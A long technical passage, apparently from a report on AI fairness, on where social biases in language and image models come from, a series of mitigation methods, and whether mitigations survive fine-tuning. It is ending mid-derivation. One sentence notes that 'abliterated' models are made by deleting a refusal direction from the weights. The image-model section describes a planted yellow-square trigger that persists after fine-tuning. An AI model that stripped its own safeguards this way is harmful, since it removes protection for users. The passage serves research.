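A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible behaves like the system that always picks the most likely word. When the evidence is unclear, it predicts whatever was most common in the data. Averaging the errors also gives small groups little weight. If a group makes up 1% of the examples, doubling the model's error on that group raises the average by only about 1%.

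Zhao and colleagues showed in 2017 that image-recognition models trained on gender-biased data were more biased than the data, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts. Thaler and colleagues found only slight amplification in OLMo. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made little difference to the base model, so something besides how the model sampled words must have contributed to the amplification.

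### Preference ratings

In post-training, people or other models rate which of two answers is better. If their ratings slightly favor stereotyped answers, training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose raters choose a stereotyped story over an otherwise equal neutral one 60% of the time. Under the standard assumptions behind direct preference optimization, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of writing the stereotyped version by

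(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. At 0.1, a common value, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that had written the two versions equally often would write the stereotyped one 98% of the time. Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, so the real effect should be smaller.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared four versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization, and after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify the workers' gender, and a separate model inferred the gender from the text.

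The odds that a character was female were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the final stage. If half of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, that share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76% after these stages. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the models' characters than of US workers.

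These results don't show much about the effect of preference ratings in particular. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.77 runs from 1.65 to 4.65, which easily includes the 2.31 from the stage before. Even the first jump is hard to interpret, because part of it may come from the prompt. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but they asked the later versions to write a story about someone.

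### Text written by earlier models

Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, known as synthetic data. The earlier models' biases then become patterns in the new model's training data, much as human writers' stereotypes do.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about how strong this effect is. It compared six models that other developers had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on either ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, or Tulu 2, a curated set of dialogues. It tested each model for 32 cognitive biases. Most were errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", but the list also included stereotyping.

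Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. ChatGPT's answers therefore seem to have affected these biases less than what Llama 2 and Mistral learned in pretraining did. But Tulu 2 also contains answers written by models, so the experiment didn't cleanly compare synthetic text with human text. It also can't show what happens when synthetic text makes up much of the pretraining data.

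### Telling the sources apart

The easiest way to find where a bias entered a model is to run the same test before and after each stage of training. This requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Someone who only has a downloaded model can often still compare the base and chat versions, if the developer released both.

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. Overall bias scores stayed roughly level after the early rise in pretraining, and post-training changed them only slightly. On a measure of stereotypes about professions, post-training raised bias by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but lowered it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Bias rose in Qwen2.5 even though Alibaba had curated the model's post-training data partly to reduce it.

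In each of these three models, the same team added noise to the representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. Then they restored the model's internal signals one place at a time to see which ones brought the preference back. Signals copied from the pretrained version into the post-trained version restored the preference about as well as the post-trained version's own signals. Post-training had apparently left the stereotype's internal representation largely intact, at least in these small models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

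This doesn't necessarily contradict the large shift that Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3, because the two studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared sentences, while Gadhia and colleagues counted characters in free-form stories. Although OLMo 3 wrote about more women after post-training, the differences between occupations persisted. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be female, and carpenters and mechanics the least.

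Comparing checkpoints can identify the stage at which a bias changed, but not what caused the change. Gadhia and colleagues searched OLMo 3's 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples to find out why the model began to write about more women. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, so neither finding explains the change.

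To find the cause of a bias, a developer has to change one part of the training, keep everything else the same, and retrain. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*, using a family of models whose training data and its order they had recorded exactly. They took four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and reran the last 7% of pretraining, about 21 billion tokens (fragments of text), from a checkpoint, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also reran the last 21% this way.

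At every size, the models gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test in which they choose whether "him" or "her" should replace an occupation in a sentence. Bias also fell on a second test, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, though the results were noisy. General language ability declined only slightly. Only the pronouns had changed, so they must have caused the difference. However, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring anti-stereotyped ones on the first test, so the swap replaced one bias with another. The experiment also shows that a bias learned early in pretraining can still change near the end, although the swap used 21 billion tokens, far more text than most people use for fine-tuning.

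Changing a whole source of data gives less predictable results. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion weights, that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit from one dataset reduced gender bias on both benchmarks, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the overall score on one benchmark by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

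Some of these differences may be random. Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models' scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so two such models would differ by up to about 3.4 points 95% of the time (2 × √2 × 1.21). If the larger models vary as much, the rise of 3.70 is probably real, but the fall of 1.85 could easily be chance. Scores for single categories are even less reliable, and those for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points between seeds.

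Swapping whole datasets between models can help when it isn't clear which part of training introduced a bias. In their main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OLMo and T5, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. They grouped the 12 results by pretraining or by instruction data, and scored each grouping's fit from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so pretraining had the clearer influence, though even its groups overlapped heavily.

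Few developers can afford to repeat an entire pretraining run, but restarting from a late checkpoint, as Biderman and colleagues did, costs a fraction as much. The developer should train from that checkpoint on both the original and the changed data, using several seeds for each, and check whether the results differ by more than the variation between seeds. Fully retraining a small prediction model like the health tool is cheap enough that the developer can test every plausible target before release.

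## Choosing a mitigation to build into the model

A developer can change the data a model learns from, the way the model represents people, the training objective, or the finished weights. Many developers combine these methods, each of which has its own drawbacks. The health tool that predicted costs needed a new prediction target, but a language model that has picked up a stereotype from millions of sentences has no such simple fix.

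### Changing the data

Filtering is the simplest method. The developer scores every document with a classifier or a list of rules, deletes the worst ones and trains on the rest. This requires control of the training data, and the developer only learns the effect after training. Filtering can also make the model more biased, for example when a biased toxicity classifier deletes harmless text in African American English.

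Rebalancing keeps all the data but changes how much each example counts. For a model that learns yes-or-no decisions, a common rule gives an example from group g with label y the weight

P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Suppose a firm's records cover 60 men and 40 women, and it hired 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Each hired man gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, and each hired woman gets 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2. The weighted hiring rate is then 50% for both groups. Weighting takes no extra compute in training, but the developer needs to know everyone's group. It also builds demographic parity into the data, so it only suits a developer who wants that standard or thinks the old decisions were unfair. And it makes the model depend heavily on the records of the ten hired women.

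Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences in which the group words have been swapped. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. List matching words for each group, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife".
2. Find every sentence that contains a listed word, and note which groups it mentions.
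3. Replace each group's words with another group's, in the same way throughout the sentence.
4. Train the model on the original and swapped sentences together, with its usual objective.

With three or more groups, the third step must replace different groups with different groups. If a sentence mentions a Christian and a Muslim, for example, turning both into Jews would remove the contrast between them. With three religions, there are six ways to assign different religions to the two people, including the original. The researchers sampled two of the other five for each sentence.

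They tested the method on BERT and GPT-2, two small older models, using part of English Wikipedia. One test measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, so the ideal score is 50%. When they trained only small added modules called adapters, the gender score fell from 60.3% to 56.0% for BERT and from 62.7% to 60.3% for GPT-2. Retraining all of GPT-2's weights lowered its score only to 61.9% and made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts such text, rose from 29.7 to 81.8, compared with 35.3 with adapters.

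The results for race and religion were weaker. In three of eight combinations of model, bias and test, none of the parameter-efficient methods reduced bias significantly. On one test of religious bias, prompt-tuning raised BERT's score from 62.9% to 83.1%. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that their word lists were the cause, since the lists for race and religion were shorter and contained more ambiguous words.

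Augmentation is meant to create balance by keeping both versions of each sentence, unlike the one-way pronoun swap in the Pythia models. Augmentation took at most about seven hours on a single graphics processor for these models of 110 to 125 million weights, but today's models are often hundreds of times larger. Swapping words also can't remove a stereotype that a text conveys without naming the group, for instance through dialect.

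### Subtracting a bias direction

Other methods change the model's internal representation of words or people instead of the data. The original method was for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, and found the main direction these differences shared.

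In general, a bias subspace consists of k perpendicular directions b₁ to b_k, each of length 1. The part of a word's vector w that lies in this subspace is its projection:

w_B = (w · b₁)b₁ + … + (w · b_k)b_k

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The method subtracts the projection and rescales what is left to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, with "she" at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8). The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to "he" is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. "She" minus "he" is (1.6, 0), so the bias direction, rescaled to length 1, is (1, 0). The projection of "nurse" onto this direction is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 to both "she" and "he".

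A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. The developer must decide which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 such words by hand and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. The method needs no retraining. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotyped before the method was applied and 6% afterward. Scores on standard tests of quality barely changed.

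In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that the method mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 99.9% of the time before projection and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before projection and 88.9% after.

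This happens because projection removes only one of 300 directions. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which appear in similar sentences. A résumé classifier could therefore still learn to favour men by relying on words that are only indirectly gendered.

The clustering result doesn't measure harm, though. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie". Words like these would cluster by topic even if nobody held stereotypes. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't infer from a projection of zero that the bias is gone.

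### Concept erasure since 2019

Later methods, known as concept erasure, are meant to make the group impossible to predict from the representation. One of them, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, which predicts the group by adding up the representation's coordinates with fixed weights. It then removes the direction the classifier used and repeats the process. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, as an adversarial game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the group while a limited transformation of the data is chosen to prevent it.

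Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact solution that needs no repeated training. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In a test that erased part-of-speech information from BERT, this method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

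The team also erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and used the erased embeddings to predict people's professions. Linear classifiers then predicted gender from the embeddings no better than chance. The typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

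A gap can remain because equal averages across all biographies don't guarantee equal averages within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear method can't generally achieve both for a yes-or-no task. This is essentially the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, applied to average scores instead of decisions. The developer therefore has to choose a standard of fairness before choosing an eraser. The paper offers a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label. In its test on chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. Fitting it requires data with both group and task labels.

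A second problem is that the proof for LEACE covers only linear classifiers. Suppose men's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can separate them. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Most neural networks can learn rules like this, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that a nonlinear classifier can easily recover an attribute after linear erasure.

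Some newer methods also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes one that removed gender almost completely from GloVe embeddings, a standard set of word vectors. This is the most direct answer to Gonen and Goldberg, whose classifier was nonlinear. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) measured how much useful information such erasure destroys. They found that more of it survived in the representations of more capable models.

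It is harder to guarantee that no information about an attribute remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* says that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether they have removed an attribute or only made it harder to recover. The paper proves that its own method removes the attribute, but the proof relies on conditions about the whole population that a developer with a finite sample can't fully check.

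### Adversarial training and penalties

Erasure edits a representation that already exists. Adversarial training shapes it during training. The model has an encoder g, which turns text x into a vector, and a classifier h, which uses the vector to predict the task label y. The developer adds an adversary k, which tries to predict the person's group a from the same vector. The objective is

min over g and h, max over k: L_task(h(g(x)), y) − λ × L_group(k(g(x)), a)

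Each L is a loss, which is large when predictions are poor, and λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary's weights to reduce its loss, which makes the whole expression larger. The second updates the encoder's weights to improve the task predictions and make the adversary's worse. With two equally common groups, the encoder has succeeded when the adversary's loss stays near log 2 (about 0.69), the loss from always giving each group a probability of 50%.

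This method can change every weight in the encoder, and it requires group labels for the training examples. It adds little computation, but the balance between the two sides can be hard to tune. If the group and the correct answer are related, a large λ forces the encoder to discard information that the task needs. Even when the adversary fails to predict the group, another classifier might still succeed.

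Explanation regularization is narrower. It penalises a model for relying on particular words, and Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used it on hate-speech classifiers that flagged harmless sentences because they mentioned a group. The loss is

L_task + α × Σ φ(w, x)²

The sum covers every word w in the text x that is on a list of sensitive words. φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when the developer deletes w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives "I am a Muslim" a hate score of 0.7, which falls to 0.2 without the word "Muslim". Then φ is 0.5, and the sentence adds 0.25α to the loss.

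Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from the social network Gab with and without this penalty. The penalty reduced the gap between the false positive rate for posts that mention a group and the overall rate from 35.6 to 18.7 points. The F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that were hateful, barely changed (37.9 to 38.1). The method needs a word list but no information about who wrote the posts. Training requires extra predictions because the model has to process each affected sentence again without the word. The method works only when the bias depends on identifiable words that the task doesn't need, and the researchers found it ineffective for gender bias.

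### Training the assistant's answers

A developer can train a chat model's answers directly. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes the desired answers to questions that tend to produce biased ones, then trains the model on them. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 385 questions such as "Who do you think is lazier, men or women?" and rewrote each in six ways, for example by calling it hypothetical or swapping the order of the groups.

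The rewrites mattered because models often declined the plain question but answered a variant of it. Adding a loosely related sentence before each question cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of unbiased answers from 61.3% to 33.8%. The researchers paired all 2,695 versions with short fixed answers such as "I can't answer that." They added the same number of ordinary factual questions so that the models could still answer them after training. Fine-tuning on this set raised the share of unbiased answers from 54.7% to more than 88.9%.

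However, the ordinary questions did not compare social groups. A model could do well on both halves by learning to refuse any question that compares two groups, even if the text contains the answer. BBQ's disambiguated questions would reveal this, so a developer who trains refusals should include similar questions in the training set.

Direct preference optimization instead takes a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimises

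−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626 at the common setting β = 0.1. The developer needs the weights and thousands of pairs, and can train either all of the weights or a small addition such as LoRA.

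Writing those pairs by hand is slow, so some developers use written principles instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle such as "avoid stereotypes" and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares further pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices become the data for preference training. Written principles make the developer's standard explicit and easy to revise, but the model that applies them may have the bias they are meant to remove.

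### Editing a finished model

Activation steering applies the projection method inside a language model. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is" through a model and found the main direction v in which its internal signals differed. As the model processes new text, steering replaces the signal h with

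h − α(h · v)v

where v has length 1 and α = 1 removes the whole component. This is closely related to concept erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering of this kind is a special case of LEACE, in which the signals have an average of zero, vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Real signals rarely meet these conditions, so plain steering usually changes more than it needs to or leaves some of the group information behind.

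Steering normally runs as extra code alongside the model, so a user who downloads only the weights doesn't get it. The developer can build it into the weights by applying the same projection to the matrices that produce the signal. People who make "abliterated" models typically use this technique to delete a direction associated with refusals.

Model editing changes a small set of weights. In BiasEdit, small helper networks learn to generate changes to chosen layers. One part of their loss pushes the model to give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equal probability, and another part keeps its predictions on unrelated sentences the same. This method needs the model's weights and a set of matched sentences, but much less computing than retraining.

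Unlearning starts from text whose influence the developer wants to reduce. A basic version minimises

L_keep − γ × L_forget

so the model gets worse at predicting the stereotyped passages while ordinary text preserves its other abilities. If γ is too large or training runs too long, the damage spreads, because the second term can keep growing without limit. The method also treats a stereotype as if it came from particular passages, when a model may have learned it from word patterns across the whole corpus.

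### When reducing one bias worsens another

Chand and colleagues tested BiasEdit, a debiasing prompt and two versions of steering on ten models of 1 to 7 billion weights. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, the prompt in 45%, steering in the last five layers in 42.5%, and steering in one layer in 35%. BiasEdit had an advantage because its helper networks trained on examples from the same benchmark.

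Their main results use a combined score:

language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one. Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the combination of these two scores for the targeted bias, and 31.5% of the measurements of other biases got significantly worse.

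The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures don't mean that bias itself rose in 31.5% of cases. For example, a model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If its stereotype score improves to 55 but its language score falls to 75, its combined score drops to 67.5. The results for religion are also imprecise, since the benchmark has only 78 religion items and a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Still, the study gives good reason to measure every bias after targeting one.

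Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a similar problem with preference training. They used 3,847 BBQ questions about gender to train Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the models on all of BBQ's categories. Average accuracy rose by 14.5, 7.6 and 3.7 percentage points, respectively, on all questions, and by 2.8, 3.7 and 2.9 points on ambiguous ones.

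Even those smaller gains overstate the benefit to other groups. The averages count gender twice, and one of the two gender entries consists of the training questions. Qwen's reported starting accuracy of 83.3% on ambiguous questions about transgender people also appears to be a misprint, since the model's other scores imply about 96.3%. Without the gender entries and with that figure corrected, the average gains on ambiguous questions are only about 1.1 points for Mistral, 0.3 for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen.

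Physical appearance got worse on ambiguous questions in all three models, even though it improved on disambiguated ones:

| Model | Ambiguous: before | Ambiguous: after | Disambiguated: before | Disambiguated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability. Training may have made the models more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text contains the answer and lowers it when it doesn't. Accuracy alone can't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. A developer who reported a single BBQ accuracy for each model would have described the training as a success for every category.

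The most obvious response is to include many groups and both types of question in the preference data, then check each category separately. Paraschou and colleagues trained on gender alone, so their experiment doesn't show whether broader training would avoid the problem.

### Comparing the methods

The experiments above used different models and tests, so their results don't show which method is best, but they do suggest when each is suitable. A developer who controls pretraining can use augmentation for stereotypes tied to words that clearly indicate a group. Erasure suits a developer who releases fixed embeddings and has settled on a standard of fairness. For a chat model, preference training is usually more practical, if the preference data covers more than one group.

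The last column of the table lists reasons to expect a mitigation to last or fade. Only tests on modified versions of the model can show which reasons matter most.

| Method | Access required | Main side effects | Why it might or might not outlast further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and rebalancing | Training data; group labels for rebalancing | Can delete minority dialects or give a few records too much influence | The model starts with weaker associations, but new data can teach them again |
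| Counterfactual augmentation | Training data, word lists and weights | Can create unnatural sentences and weaken language ability; less reliable for race and religion | Balanced associations may be widespread in the weights, but unbalanced new text pushes against them |
| Projection and concept erasure | Embeddings or internal signals; word lists or group labels | Can remove useful information; indirect or nonlinear clues may remain | Lasts in the embeddings while they stay fixed, but a new classifier can use the remaining clues |
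| Adversarial training | Weights, task data and group labels | Can reduce accuracy when group and task are related | The encoder may keep its habits, but the adversary is no longer there to enforce them |
| Explanation regularization | Weights, task data and a word list | Misses bias that doesn't depend on the listed words | May last if the new task gives no reward for using those words |
| Supervised examples | Weights and written answers | Can teach blanket refusals | The answers may carry over to similar questions, but new examples can replace them |
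| Preference training, with or without written principles | Weights and pairs of answers | Can worsen untargeted biases; a model used as judge adds its own | May carry over to new tasks, but often leaves the underlying associations in place |
| Unlearning | Weights, text to forget and text to keep | Can damage other abilities | The model may relearn the association from a few new examples |
| Activation steering | Internal signals, or weights if built in | Often too weak; can reduce coherence | Copies lose it if it runs as separate code; if built in, training can restore the direction |
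| Model editing | Weights and matched sentences | Results vary widely between models | Fine-tuning may leave the edited weights alone, overwrite them or work around them |

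## Testing classifiers trained from a debiased model

The most direct way to learn whether a mitigation lasts is to build it into a model, fine-tune the model on an ordinary task and measure the bias of the fine-tuned model. Between 2020 and 2022, three teams did this or something close to it with small language and image models. Their results seem to conflict. One mitigation partly survived, another made almost no difference, and some biases persisted even though the new training data didn't contain them.

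All three experiments are relevant to the bias transfer hypothesis. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, define it as the theory that social biases a language model picks up in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. If classifiers inherit their bias from the base model, mitigating it there could improve every classifier built on that model, but doing so achieves little if they learn their bias from the fine-tuning data. The hypothesis is about whether biases survive fine-tuning, though, and a mitigation may be more or less durable than the bias it replaces.

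### Mitigating first and fine-tuning afterwards

Jin and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights. They first trained it to detect hate speech with explanation regularization, which penalizes the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". Then they replaced the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into a decision, and fine-tuned the whole model on new posts without the penalty. In the simplest test, each stage used a different half of one collection of Gab posts.

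Their most reliable measure used 77,000 hateful and harmless template sentences that mention group names. It adds up, over every name z, the difference between two false positive rates (FPR):

gap = Σ |FPR for sentences with z − FPR for all sentences|

They also measured the gap on real Gab posts, and the share of harmless New York Times sentences mentioning a group that the classifier correctly let through:

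| Training | Gap on template sentences | Gap on Gab posts | Times sentences let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only, no mitigation | 21.5 | 35.6 | 68.6% |
| Both halves in turn, no mitigation | 17.7 | 37.4 | 75.4% |
| First half with mitigation, then second half without | 10.0 | 34.3 | 81.4% |
| Second half only, with mitigation | 4.8 | 18.7 | 84.1% |

The second row separates the effect of the mitigation from the effect of training on more posts. Extra training alone cut the template gap from 21.5 to 17.7. Adding the penalty upstream cut it to 10.0, about 60% of the way from 17.7 to the 4.8 that direct mitigation achieved.

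On real Gab posts, the upstream mitigation barely helped. The gap was 34.3 with it and 35.6 without it, a difference within the variation between unmitigated runs. Jin and colleagues trust this measure less because it uses fewer sentences, but it was precise enough to detect the effect of direct mitigation. A likelier explanation for the weak result is that the penalty targets group names, and template sentences contain little else, while real posts contain many other cues.

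The benefit shrank when the second task differed from the first. For a model trained first on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and then on posts from Gab, the template gap was 14.0 without the upstream penalty and 12.2 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In a test of dialect bias, classifiers labeled 79.0% of tweets in African American English harmless after plain transfer and 81.2% after upstream adversarial training. Upstream mitigation isn't always weaker than direct mitigation, which reached only 76.6% to 77.5% on this test.

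In the least similar pair of tasks, the model learned to predict occupations from biographies and then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The measure of bias was the difference in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. This difference was 8.0 for a model trained only on the second task, 10.5 after transfer without mitigation and 9.3 after transfer with mitigation. Mitigation therefore removed about half of the bias that the first task had added.

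Combining mitigations for several biases in one model was less stable. With one combination of three, five of six runs produced a pronoun model that barely worked.

Jin and colleagues also looked at why the mitigation lasted when it did. During the second round of training, they tracked how much the classifier relied on group names and how sensitive that reliance was to small changes in the weights. Both started low in the mitigated model and stayed low. After the first round, the model could apparently detect hate speech without using the names, so further training on that task did little to restore its reliance on them. This suggests that a mitigation is more likely to last when the new task can also be done without the biased cue.

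### When the fine-tuning data bring the bias

Steed and colleagues also used RoBERTa, but they applied a projection method to its word embeddings before fine-tuning it to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography. The researchers had deleted the pronouns from the dataset of more than 400,000 biographies, so the model could infer gender only from indirect clues such as "mother".

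The researchers measured upstream bias by comparing how strongly the model associated "she" and "he" with an occupation in sentences such as "she is a nurse". Projection reduced this bias as intended, but after fine-tuning, the model still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even when the researchers subtracted 50 times the usual projection, the gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the unmitigated model.

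A model with no pretraining started from random weights, so it couldn't have inherited a stereotype, yet its gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce most of the pattern.

Steed and colleagues then fitted a regression that, leaving out its other controls, has the form

log(women's true positive rate / men's) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of biographies about women

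A 10% increase in the share of biographies about women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true positive rates. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one projection achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. These are correlations, and the share of women in an occupation may be a proxy for other features of its biographies.

Changing that share directly had little effect. When the researchers removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the gaps still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Balancing the numbers doesn't change how people write about male and female surgeons, so the indirect clues remain. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and also found that rebalancing failed. They then deleted the 75 common words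 whose embeddings were closest to pronouns such as "he" and "she", which reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation.

Pretraining mattered more in Steed and colleagues' second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They removed every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original gaps), while those of the model without pretraining bore almost no relation to the originals (0.09). The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. It had probably learned that association from the web, and the new data contained nothing to correct it.

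### Biases that survive because they never come up

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, studied the same situation in image models. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on the altered collection. Then they fine-tuned the model on other image tasks without yellow squares. To measure the surviving bias, they added the square to test images that the model had classified correctly and counted how often it now got them wrong.

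The square still misled the models after fine-tuning. The effect was strongest when the researchers trained only the last layer, and weaker when they trained all the layers. With all layers trained, their main model, ResNet-18, was more vulnerable than the other designs they tried. They then put yellow squares on random fine-tuning images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they trained the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layer.

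Because a yellow square is unlikely to matter in decisions such as hiring, the researchers also tested biases that involve people. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 faces of old men, 1,000 of old women, 1,000 of young men and 4,000 of young women. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women, with no men. The model still tended to classify men as old, whether they had fine-tuned one layer or all of them. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias when they trained only the last layer.

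A third test used a bias that ImageNet already contained, which leads models trained on it to associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball category, then added yellow circles to the test images. The circles skewed the predictions of the fine-tuned models but not those of models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

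### The linear case

A simple model explains how a bias can survive in this way. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for its weights, x for the inputs of one training example, y for the correct label (0 or 1) and η for the size of each training step. Ordinary gradient training, with a standard loss, changes the weights by

w ← w − η × (σ(w · x) − y) × x

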